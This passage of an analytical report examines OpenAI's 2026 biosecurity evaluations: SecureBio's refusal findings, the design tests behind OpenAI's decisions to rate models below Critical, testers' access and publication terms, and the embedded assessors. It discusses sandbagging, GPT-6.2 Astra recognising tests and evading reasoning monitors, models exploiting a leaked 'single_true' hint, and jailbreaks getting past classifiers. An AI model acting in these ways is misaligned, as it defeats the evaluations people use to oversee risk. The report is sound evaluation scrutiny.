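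OpenAI's results also show a trade-off. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the share of harmless biology prompts that the model handled without refusing rose from 91.7% to 98.9%, but the share of severe prompts that received safe responses fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. OpenAI called this fall a "slight safety regression". SecureBio's finding also suggests a regression, but a much larger one.

On BioTIER, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 was tested with its classifiers on and GPT-5.5 was not, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how the released version of GPT-5.5 would behave.

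### The refusal failure in GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the classifiers off, refused only 2.1% of requests on the screening-evasion test. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in the same conditions. SecureBio reported the drop to OpenAI in its interim findings and then received an updated version that refused 100%.

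GPT-6.2 Astra had become willing to attempt a task that GPT-6 Astra always declined. Its capability hadn't jumped, since its helpful-only score was slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra's. A test of capability alone would have missed the problem.

In SecureBio's test, every version with production safeguards refused every request, so nobody using the model with its full safeguards would have got this help. However, the classifiers accounted for nearly all of these refusals, and SecureBio noted that someone might get past them with a jailbreak and that OpenAI may disable them for vetted users. If the classifiers missed five dangerous requests in every 100, a model that refused only 2% of requests itself would answer nearly all five, while a model that refused everything would answer none. In UK AISI's tests of GPT-5, the monitor had made up for weak refusals.

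This is also the clearest case in which SecureBio's testing changed an OpenAI model before release. The change was possible because SecureBio had access to a version without classifiers, since the production versions looked perfect on this test.

The 100% refusal rate after the fix is good evidence that OpenAI dealt with the reported problem, but weaker evidence that it fixed the underlying cause. OpenAI knew which kind of request the model had failed to refuse. If it trained the model specifically on such requests, the refusal rate would recover even if the model was still too willing to help with other dangerous tasks. Testing the model on kinds of requests that SecureBio hadn't reported would be a better check.

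GPT-5.5 wasn't strict either, fully or partly refusing 23% of attempts on an older version of the screening test. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that, without the classifiers' help, OpenAI's models have varied a good deal in how firmly they refuse this sort of work.

### What the models could do for experts

SecureBio's conversations with the models produced evidence that the question sets couldn't. One of its biologists gave GPT-5.5 a research aim and a set of samples, and asked what experiments to run. The plan largely matched an unpublished follow-up study, so the model couldn't have looked it up. The biologist then showed GPT-5.5 two figures from that study, and it interpreted them correctly and more completely than GPT-5.4 did.

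That is only one example, and the follow-up may have been an obvious next step to anyone in the field. But SecureBio saw similar quality elsewhere and compared the model's plans to ambitious postdoctoral projects. GPT-5.5 was also more likely than older models such as o3 to answer that it didn't know something. It still made mistakes. In one case it misread a paper and defended the false conclusion until the expert pointed out the error.

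SecureBio concluded that the potential of GPT-5.5 to help expert actors with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". It based this on the model's reasoning, its blind spots about dual-use subjects and the uncertainty over jailbreaks. CAISI had tested the same model and found no broad increase over GPT-5 in how much it helped experts. Both findings can be right, because CAISI measured the change from an earlier model and SecureBio described the remaining risk.

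SecureBio's staff used the helpful-only version of Sol and found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks. It could plan a long scientific project and coordinate other AI agents to carry it out, but it still needed a person to supply judgement and perspective. OpenAI reported that the people who could benefit included laboratory experts with little computing experience. A test of novices would miss this plausible route to harm, because these experts already have the practical skills that most participants in Active Site's trial lacked.

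Most of this evidence does not affect OpenAI's ratings, because helping an expert with a known pathogen falls between High and Critical. It still matters for the safeguards, because OpenAI's threat model for them includes such experts.

### How OpenAI summarised the findings

OpenAI's system cards include summaries of SecureBio's work. For GPT-5.5 and Sol, SecureBio's published text allows a direct comparison:

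| SecureBio's finding | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 could help experts with sophisticated planning | Included, almost word for word |
| GPT-5.5 redirected dual-use requests much as GPT-5.4 did | Changed to "stronger guardrails" than the previous leading model |
| GPT-5.5's refusals sometimes contained part of the answer | Left out |
| Some of GPT-5.5's refusals gave way without a concerted attack | Left out, though OpenAI says SecureBio didn't systematically test jailbreaks |
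| Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift" | Strengthened to "substantial uplift to some actors" |
| Sol's answers occasionally included hazardous information with the classifiers off | Left out |
| Sol refused 66% of high-risk BioTIER prompts | Left out of the biology and safeguards sections |

OpenAI reported the findings about capability fairly. It kept SecureBio's most worrying conclusion about GPT-5.5 and used a stronger word for Sol's help to experts than SecureBio's public summary did. It also disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had got worse at World-Class Biology. The omissions in the table all concern safeguards, where an unfavourable result could have delayed a release.

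The change to "stronger guardrails" is the hardest to justify. SecureBio wrote that GPT-5.5's behaviour was "consistent with previous leading OAI models such as GPT-5.4", whereas OpenAI presented it as an improvement. OpenAI may have worked from an earlier draft with different wording. SecureBio's biologists also said the two models were difficult to compare because they had different guardrails when tested, which is a reason not to claim an improvement.

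OpenAI has a better excuse for leaving out the 66% result, because SecureBio ran BioTIER after the limited release, too late for the card published with it. OpenAI could have included the result in the July card if SecureBio had finished by then, but that card repeated the earlier summary word for word. OpenAI could also have added the result later, since it revised the July card in August to add new results on another kind of attack. Readers of the card see only OpenAI's own, much better results and have no reason to suspect that an outside test went badly.

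The GPT-6 Astra card has a similar gap. OpenAI says that SecureBio's assessment covered knowledge tasks, agent tasks, refusals and questioning by hand, but OpenAI's summary gives results only for the knowledge and agent tasks.

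## How OpenAI ruled out Critical in 2026

SecureBio found that OpenAI's 2026 models could help experts. A model is Critical if it can help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the work alone. OpenAI rated every flagship model it released in 2026 below Critical in biology and chemistry, mainly because the models scored badly on a handful of design and prediction tests.

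Low scores are reassuring only if a Critical model would have scored higher. OpenAI has since dropped two of the three tests it relied on in July, and a person who picked one answer at random each time would have passed one of them.

### From the definition to a test score

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI supposes that designing the pathogen is an important obstacle to creating a new threat. It tests for this skill indirectly, using harmless tasks about proteins and DNA that require some of the same knowledge, and sets an indicative threshold for each. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the threshold on all three tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat any model in the family as Critical.

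The packaging test comes from the company Dyno Therapeutics and concerns AAV, a virus that gene therapies use as a carrier. Changes to the virus's protein shell affect how well it packages its DNA. The model gets laboratory measurements for 5,000 variants of the shell and predicts the results for 1,000 others. A score of 1 means the model ranked the 1,000 variants in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking was no better than random.

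In the binding test, the model is given five very similar proteins, all designed to attach to the same spot on a target, and must identify which ones attach. Only one does, but OpenAI doesn't tell the model that.

In the DNA test, the model must turn a random sequence of 3,000 letters into one that binds strongly to a particular transcription factor, a protein that helps control genes. Across 550 tasks, OpenAI counts how often the model's sequence beats one from Ledidi, a free design program.

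| Model | Packaging | Binding | DNA design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 3.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.528 | 0.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | – | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.529 | 7.6% | 13.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.528 | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| **Threshold in July 2026** | 0.600 | 30% | 90% |

Only the packaging scores come near a threshold, and they are almost identical for three generations of models that differ greatly in other ways. The models could write and run code, so perhaps all three fitted a similar statistical model to the 5,000 examples and got about as much from the data as that method allows. In that case the test is a poor measure of how much biology they know. OpenAI's only published comparison is a score of 0.288 for a simple method based on ESM-2, a free protein model. A score from a skilled data scientist with the same files would show whether 0.600 is achievable.

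### Where the thresholds came from

For the High tests, OpenAI mostly had human experts answer the same questions and used their scores. For binding and DNA design, it surveyed 20 independent experts and added the judgement of its own specialists. The packaging threshold is "preliminary" and is based on advice from experts inside and outside the company.

OpenAI changed these thresholds within a few months. The GPT-5.5 card of April set them at 50% for binding and 80% for DNA design, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) still used both figures on 3 June. By 9 July, OpenAI had lowered the binding threshold to 30%, which was more cautious, and raised the DNA design threshold to 90%, which was less cautious. No model was close to any of the four figures, so the changes did not affect any rating.

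OpenAI justified both the 30% and 50% thresholds by arguing that biological projects have many steps and errors compound, so a model becomes much more useful only when its success rate at each step is fairly high. If a project has five steps and each works half the time, all five work only about 3% of the time. But the argument assumes that a scientist gets one try at each step. If a step works 30% of the time and the scientist makes ten independent tries, at least one will work 97% of the time. The binding test has only five candidates, so a laboratory could test them all.

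In June, OpenAI ruled that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-science version of GPT-5.5 for approved organisations, was below Critical. The model is intended for experts, so OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI also did not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers in real time. The only design tests in the model's card were on binding and DNA design, and OpenAI dropped both soon afterwards.

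### How a guesser would have done on protein binding

Astra scored 0.0% on binding. Naming one of the five proteins at random would be right 20% of the time, so a lack of ability alone may not explain the score.

The scoring makes the gap wider than that. In the April and July cards, OpenAI reports binding results as "pass@4", which gives a model credit if any of four attempts is right. Four independent guesses, each with a 20% chance of being right, would all miss 41% of the time (0.8^4), so the guesser would score 59%, above both the April and July thresholds.

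OpenAI doesn't spell out how it marks an answer that names the right protein along with others. It must count as wrong, though, or a model could get full marks by naming all five every time. There are 32 possible answers, from none of the proteins to all of them, and only one is correct:

| Method of guessing | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in four |
|---|---|---|
| Name one protein at random | 20% | 59% |
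| Choose any of the 32 answers at random | 3% | 12% |

Every model in OpenAI's results did worse than either kind of guesser, most likely because the models rarely named exactly one protein. All five candidates are alike, and all had high confidence scores from AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures. That makes "all of them" and "none of them" natural answers, but both score zero.

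This would also explain why the scores don't rise with the models' ability. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing per answer as GPT-5.5, scored lower. Sol's 7.6% isn't necessarily progress, because a model would get the same score if it named a single protein, chosen at random, in about a tenth of its attempts.

OpenAI found another flaw when it read the models' transcripts. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI had left a variable in the test environment whose name included "single_true", and some unfinished versions of its models worked out from this that there was only one binder. With that hint, a model could pass by guessing. Neither a pass nor a failure could show whether a model understood proteins, so OpenAI was right to retire the test. OpenAI mentions the leaked hint but not the comparison with guessing, which was just as damaging and which it could have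 made before it used the test.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence across five targets that proteins designed by GPT-6 models bind. Designing a protein that binds is a different task from picking the one binder among five lookalikes, but this evidence makes it hard to keep reading the 0.0% score as a sign that these models know little about binding.

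### Marking a model against another model

OpenAI retired the DNA test because it scored models against predictions rather than laboratory results. The predictions, of how strongly each sequence would bind, came from a family of programs called BPNet. A model could score well by learning BPNet's mistakes, and OpenAI expected this to become harder to distinguish from real skill as models improved.

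The comparison with Ledidi may also have been unfair. Ledidi is a gradient-based method, which means it changes a sequence step by step to raise a predictive program's score. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same program also scored the results. If it did, Ledidi had an advantage, because it was optimising directly for the score used to judge it.

OpenAI's reason for requiring a 90% win rate is partly sound. An expert can already download Ledidi, so a model that only matches it, winning about half the time, adds nothing. But an expert who wanted help would probably use the model and the specialised program together, which a contest between the two doesn't measure.

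Two of the three tests behind the July ruling turned out to be poor, and scores on the third may have hit a ceiling. The ruling itself has held up better, since OpenAI later ran two of its replacement tests on Sol, which scored well below the threshold on both.

### The replacement tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept the packaging test in September and added three more. It says it had begun replacing the old tests before it started testing Astra. The new tests use unpublished results from real experiments, so a model can't have seen the answers in training, and its answers aren't scored against another program's predictions.

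One test uses SHP2, a well-studied human protein. Velocity Bio, a company that runs laboratory tests for drug discovery, measured 411 versions of it that each differ by a single building block. The model gets about half the measurements and predicts the rest. Its score is the share of the variation in the results that its predictions explain.

Another uses measurements of how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses let a test virus into cells with receptors from 35 mammals. The model predicts and ranks results that OpenAI has withheld from it. Academic researchers had already done the experiment, using test viruses that couldn't reproduce.

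The last is about phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria carry). Researchers let the two evolve together for 30 days and sequenced them daily. At each checkpoint, the model predicts which mutations will appear next.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | – |
| SHP2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
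| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Phage evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | – | 13.13 | 12.58 |

Astra reached none of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The helpful-only version scored about the same as the ordinary one, so refusals don't explain the low scores.

In the phage test, the model gives every possible mutation a weight, and its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the mutations that really happened. Assuming natural logarithms and an average over mutations, the threshold of 9.40 means a typical probability of about 1 in 12,000, and Astra's 13.13 means about 1 in 500,000, so Astra would have had to give the right mutations about 42 times more weight to reach the threshold.

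OpenAI doesn't say how many mutations were possible, so readers can't tell whether Astra's score of 13.13 is better than guessing. A forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over N possible mutations scores ln N. Guessing would match Astra's score if there were about 500,000 possible mutations, and do worse if there were five million. After the binding test, the first thing OpenAI should publish for this test is a comparison with guessing.

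The threshold may also be out of reach because the model lacks information rather than skill. OpenAI based it partly on a simple forecast that uses mutations that recurred in other populations from the experiment. The model has only the history of the population it is forecasting. If forecasting evolution in that system depends mostly on knowing which mutations tend to recur, an expert biologist with the same information as the model might fail too.

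OpenAI says that setting thresholds for the three new tests was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts, and expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more. The main problem is that nobody has seen a model cross from harmless to dangerous on a task like predicting SHP2 activity, so the experts were guessing. A larger survey would average out individual quirks, but its respondents would be guessing too. OpenAI doesn't publish how much the 14 experts disagreed, though that would at least show how uncertain they were.

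Astra would still fail the SHP2 and cell entry tests if OpenAI lowered their thresholds by a quarter, which supports OpenAI's case for ruling out Critical. But Astra would pass the packaging test if the threshold were 0.52, and OpenAI hasn't said how many passes would lead it to consider a Critical rating.

In October, OpenAI used the same four tests on GPT-Rosalind-6, the successor to its life-science model. In the November results for GPT-6.2, Mowshowitz saw a small net gain on the Critical tests and a slight decline on the High tests.

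### Whether failing the stand-ins rules out the danger

OpenAI makes its best argument in its description of the SHP2 test. In the test, a model predicts the effect of one change to a familiar protein, with half the answers supplied. This is a more constrained problem than designing something new, so a model that can't solve it probably can't design something new either.

This is the kind of argument that Righetti had asked for with o1, but it also assumes that the dangerous task depends on the skill being tested. OpenAI describes accurate prediction as a way to reduce trial and error, which saves time and money. An expert with a good laboratory and patience can run more experiments instead. A model that predicts poorly could still help such an expert a great deal by planning the work, finding obscure papers or explaining failed results, and SecureBio found the 2026 models good at these tasks.

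The tests also measure what the model can do alone, while this half of the definition concerns an expert using the model. An uplift study like Active Site's, but with experienced scientists and a harmless design problem, would measure this directly. OpenAI cites no such study in its case against a Critical rating. The closest evidence is CAISI's brief finding on how much GPT-5.5 helped experts.

Stein-Perlman objects that test scores are only a lower bound on a model's abilities. This is harmless on the High tests, since the models mostly pass them anyway, but OpenAI can't rule out Critical without an upper bound.

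### Inventing a threat

In July, OpenAI named pathogen design as an obstacle for experts trying to create a new threat. By September it had added "creative ideation", or coming up with the idea for the threat, in the Astra card, but none of the four tests measures creative ideation.

OpenAI tried to fill the gap for GPT-6.2 Astra with new exercises. Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, a post on the newsletter Paired Ends. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a helpful-only version of the model in a secure setting and tried to get sensitive information from it about known and new threats. They judged it weak at open-ended ideas and wrote that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios.

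This is probably the best evidence for OpenAI's ruling, because it concerns the danger itself and comes from people who would recognise a worrying idea. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold the details. But the exercise doesn't quite fit the rating. The experts were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might early on. An expert would bring a partly formed idea and ask the model to criticise and improve it, which the same two people could have tested in the same exercise.

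Turner also describes two exploratory tests of scientific judgement. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, the model must develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI uses EUREKA-Bench because open-ended creativity might lead to threats that are hard to foresee. Both tests are closer than protein prediction to what an expert might want from a collaborator, though Bio-Probe's sample is very small.

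### The full engineering cycle

A model would also meet the Critical definition if it could make a known agent entirely by itself, even if it could not design a new one. The tests behind the July and September rulings all cover prediction and design, so a model could fail every one of them and still be able to run a laboratory.

Until November, the closest evidence came from SecureBio's work with Sol, which still needed human judgement on long computational projects. That is some reason to think Sol fell short of full automation, though nobody had tested whether it could handle samples.

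OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra includes a more direct test by Sequitur Research, which Turner quotes at length. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its results. This would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without further guidance once a run had started.

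OpenAI calls the test exploratory and has no indicative threshold for it yet, so no score could have counted as a pass or a failure. It has less excuse for that here than with the protein tests, because the definition of Critical nearly supplies a threshold: whether a model can finish without human help. OpenAI would still have to decide how often the model must succeed and how realistic the laboratory must be.

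The simulation could overstate or understate the risk. It assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility that few attackers could use, which makes the task easier than it would be for most of them. It also includes only the mishaps its designers thought of, and most people in Active Site's trial failed at the practical work. But a model that failed in the simulator because it lacked a particular instrument control might succeed with better software. The test is a sensible start, but OpenAI had already ruled out Critical for several models without such a test.

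### Could the models be holding back?

A model might also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz raised this possibility about the GPT-6.2 biology results, but said the worry came more from a general concern about sandbagging than from the scores. There is some basis for the worry, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

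Sandbagging would do the most damage at the Critical boundary, because a model could avoid restrictions just by deliberately doing badly on the Critical tests. A model that holds back on a test for High but still passes gets the same rating.

The published scores are mixed evidence on whether the models failed deliberately. They could have scored 0.0% on the binding test without trying to fail, because naming several proteins or none also scores zero. On an ordinary multiple-choice exam, 0.0% would be suspicious, since a candidate has to know the right answers to avoid all of them. On the packaging test, the models clearly made an effort, as they scored far above the simple ESM-2 method. This counts against deliberate failure, though they could still have held back some of their ability.

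OpenAI could check this fairly easily. The packaging test comes with thousands of measurements and the SHP2 test with hundreds, so an engineer could fit standard prediction software to the same data and compare its scores with the model's. A model that can write that software but scores well below it is either careless or holding back, and its transcripts might show which. The helpful-only scores don't rule out holding back, because removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily remove a habit of underperforming.

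### Outside opinion, and the states left out of the definition

Mowshowitz leaned against a Critical rating in biology for the GPT-6.2 models, but wasn't confident. He added that the question would be more worrying if OpenAI hadn't already rated both models Critical in cybersecurity. He is partly right, because tighter security around a model's weights and closer monitoring of its internal use also protect against biological misuse. But the filters that restrict what customers may ask about pathogens are separate, and in biology they remain at the High standard.

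Biosecurity specialists have mostly commented on the risk rather than on OpenAI's rating. When SecureBio called GPT-5.5's potential to help expert planners "critical", it meant the word in its everyday sense. SecureBio saw mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra, which give OpenAI no new reason to raise the rating. Together with the two pandemic experts' verdict, this makes it more likely than not that OpenAI was right about experts and new threats. There is too little evidence on full automation to judge either way.

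Neither High nor Critical refers to what a state weapons programme could do with a model. With its teams of experts, proper laboratories and years to work, a state could gain a good deal from a model that only made its scientists faster at work on known agents. That would not make the model Critical. CAISI's national security scenarios may have covered some of this, but OpenAI doesn't say in its summary.

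Leaving out states matters even if refusals and filters were never going to stop a government, because the rating also determines how well OpenAI must guard the model against theft, and states are the most capable thieves. Under the present definitions, OpenAI decides how much protection a model needs from a foreign intelligence service by asking what a novice or a single expert could do with it. Stein-Perlman's complaint that the security rules name no particular attackers comes close to this objection.

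## The time, access and freedom to publish that testers were given

OpenAI decides how long outside testers have with a model, which version they get and, for much of their work, what they may publish. These terms became a public issue in April 2025, days before the release of o3, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) said the time had fallen from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week by 2025. Some researchers inside OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as the creation of biological weapons.

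The newspaper's sources also complained that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of its models instead of the final ones, according to *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, Borgmann's short blog summary of the report. That was certainly true of o1, since most of OpenAI's published biology scores for it came from near-final versions.

METR had a similar complaint about o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR expected the model to score higher if testers worked harder to draw out its abilities. METR wasn't testing biology, but biology testers face the same problem, because they will underestimate a model if they haven't yet found the best way to use it. METR also said that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risk.

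OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. That summer it gave more detail in a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 had received both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final launch candidates. The US institute had tested the model's biological capabilities, and the British institute had tested its chemical and biological capabilities and an early version of the safeguards. Asked for the longest continuous access any outside tester had been given, OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" rather than the next option, "more than three weeks".

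This answers the complaint about versions fairly well, at least for o3, but does much less to answer the one about time. The longest access was two to three weeks, about a tenth of the six months for GPT-4, so other testers may well have had only days. OpenAI now releases models more often and in smaller steps, which need less testing than large ones. But a short test is acceptable only if it leaves time for the work that could change the rating or the safeguards.

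### From first access to launch in 2026

SecureBio's reports make it possible to check how much time one biology tester had with later models.

| Model | SecureBio's access | Release | What SecureBio tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2–9 April | Later in April | Two pre-release versions with the filters off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No dates in its summary | 26 June (limited), 9 July (general) | A launch candidate with the filters off, a helpful-only version and, after the limited release, the safeguards |
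| GPT-6 Astra | – | 3 September | A version with the filters off and a helpful-only version |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | From 26 October, final report on 13 November | 17 November | Versions with the filters off, a helpful-only version and versions with full safeguards |

SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, six of them weekdays. This was enough time for its automated tests. It ran two sets of agent tasks and repeated its four knowledge tests at least ten times each, enough to measure the virology score to within 0.3 percentage points. Its three biologists also questioned the model for roughly one working day each.

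SecureBio did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks in that week. More time might have helped, although UK AISI needed only six hours to break the same model's cybersecurity safeguards. Even with more time, SecureBio could not have tested the complete safeguards because the filters were switched off.

The testing schedule for GPT-6.2 Astra was longer. SecureBio delivered its first findings after four days, including the model's failure to refuse requests on the screening test. OpenAI supplied new versions a week later, and SecureBio had another week to test them before it delivered its final report, 18 days after it first had access. The model launched on day 22. This was much better than a single report at the end, because OpenAI had time to fix the problem and SecureBio had time to check the fix.

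The last stage still left little time for fixes. The final report arrived on a Friday and the launch was the following Tuesday, with one full working day between them. OpenAI had taken seven days to supply a new version after the first findings. If the final report had contained an equally serious problem, a fix that took as long would have arrived on 20 November, three days after the launch. OpenAI would have had to postpone the release or launch with a known fault, as it did when it released GPT-5 with the gap that UK AISI had found.

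The dates for the two summer models give less evidence of how long testers had. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations and released it generally 13 days later. SecureBio ran its BioTIER safeguard test after the limited release. Staged releases like this could let testers try the real product before the public has it, provided the company waits for their results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after warning that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity, so any outside biology tests that began after the warning had less than four weeks before release.

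Testers who attack safeguards have generally had longer than those who measure capability. UK AISI started work on the safeguards for ChatGPT agent about two months before its launch, and four private organisations attacked those of GPT-5.6 for more than a month. The claim that testing shrank from months to days is therefore too simple for OpenAI's biology work after April 2025. It fits SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 quite well, but not the work on safeguards.

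None of these schedules is long enough for a laboratory uplift study. Participants in Active Site's trial worked for up to eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out exactly eight weeks apart, so a trial that started on the day the first was released would have been finishing as OpenAI replaced it. An extra week or two before each launch wouldn't be enough. OpenAI would have to give researchers access to a model months before its release, or accept that laboratory evidence will always concern an older model.

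### Which version the testers saw

In April 2025, the complaint was that testers saw versions that were too early. In September 2026, Apollo Research made nearly the opposite complaint in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, that outsiders had often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. It argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in involved a model still in development.

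Both complaints are reasonable because they concern different dangers. A tester needs the version customers will get, with its safeguards, to judge what they could do with it. Judging the risk while a company is still developing a model and using it internally requires much earlier access. The High rating in biology is mainly about customers, so late testing can work. At Critical, OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development, so an outside test that detected Critical capability a week before launch would come months after those safeguards should have been in place.

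Testers measuring a model's capability can gain more from a version that doesn't refuse requests than from extra time. SecureBio had no such "helpful-only" version of GPT-5.5, and another month with the ordinary version would mostly have produced more refusals on the protein-design tasks.

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it normally gives testers models meant for the public, and provides deeper access, such as helpful-only versions, when a test requires it. By that standard, SecureBio should have received a helpful-only version of GPT-5.5, but it did not. OpenAI provided one for ChatGPT agent the year before and for the three models after GPT-5.5, so the omission looks like an exception, though an odd one for a test of dangerous capabilities.

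Testers also depend on OpenAI to tell them how close their version is to the one it will release. SecureBio had several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported results for the one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". Before the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio could test configurations with the full production safeguards, the best access it has described so far.

UK AISI couldn't verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after OpenAI changed them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The newsletter accepted that the updated safeguards might be robust, and OpenAI said testers it had hired confirmed that the safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak OpenAI had verified. But those testers answered to OpenAI, and the institute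 had just found a weakness in the safeguards. The same could happen in biology whenever OpenAI changes a filter after the last outside test.

### What testers may publish

Outside testers sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish about their assessments. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and check facts. In November 2025 it published excerpts from its contracts that show the extent of these powers.

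Under one excerpt, a tester may use its own work in research publications only if OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. OpenAI's confidential information includes everything its unreleased models produce and the work a tester creates with them. A version stops being "non-public" when OpenAI releases it to the general public. But OpenAI doesn't release helpful-only versions, so results from them, which are the best evidence of what a model can do, stay confidential unless OpenAI permits publication. A separate excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester would need permission even to disclose them. Another lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

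The excerpts are only illustrations, and OpenAI doesn't say which testers signed them. In its 2025 survey answers, OpenAI described the same basic division, in which anyone who independently tests a released model can publish without approval, but results from before release need approval. OpenAI has the final say on what its system cards contain, but said that it shows testers any summary of their work before release. If it did this in April 2026, SecureBio had a chance to object to the claim that GPT-5.5 had "stronger guardrails" than its predecessor, which doesn't match SecureBio's own report.

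OpenAI had the power to approve METR's review of the gpt-oss study and its earlier report on GPT-5. METR didn't change its conclusions in either, but it made one material edit to the gpt-oss review at OpenAI's request. METR had compared a draft of the study with the published version to describe OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria for its risk thresholds. It removed the comparison because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

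The edit removed evidence about the thresholds, which OpenAI was already refusing to discuss in detail. It left METR's criticism in place, and companies often keep drafts confidential. Readers know about the edit only because METR disclosed it. If a tester didn't mention such changes, readers would think nothing had been cut.

SecureBio says that OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of its models but that SecureBio kept control over its methods. It has also published results unfavourable to OpenAI, including the 66% refusal rate for Sol and the refusal failure in GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as scores from helpful-only versions. Any requirement for OpenAI's approval has therefore not blocked all unfavourable results. In its public summaries, however, SecureBio claims control only over its methods, not over publication.

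SecureBio also reviewed its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions for independent assessments. The standard requires testers to document the conditions they worked under, which helps readers judge how independent a test was, but it can't oblige OpenAI to grant better conditions. SecureBio says only that it aims to follow the standard.

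Publication can also come too late to be useful at launch. SecureBio posted its summary on GPT-6.2 Astra on 2 December, 19 days after it gave OpenAI the final report and 15 days after the launch. Anyone judging OpenAI's rating on launch day had to rely on the company's account of the results.

The government institutes work under their own voluntary agreements with OpenAI. They published a report on o1 in their own names, but since then the public has heard about their biological testing mainly from OpenAI.

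### The embedded assessors

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published its priorities for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles. In one area, OpenAI wants assessors with partial inside knowledge to test whether safeguards prevent uplift in biology and cybersecurity. Under the principles, companies get time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and may request redactions.

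Another area is the review of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is managing a particular risk adequately. A safety case consists of specific claims that can be tested against evidence. The statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is below Critical in biology is such a claim, so OpenAI's own principles would allow outsiders to examine the rating as well as the safeguards.

OpenAI didn't start there. On 16 November, it announced its first four embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

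| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a monitoring assessment planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

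None of these assignments covers biology. They could contribute indirectly, because if Apollo Research or METR found models hiding their abilities, OpenAI would have to re-examine the low scores on its Critical tests. But a poor test, such as the protein-binding test, can produce a wrong rating even when a model hides nothing, and no embedded assessor is checking for poor tests.

The publication terms are better than those in the 2025 contract excerpts. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.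 OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

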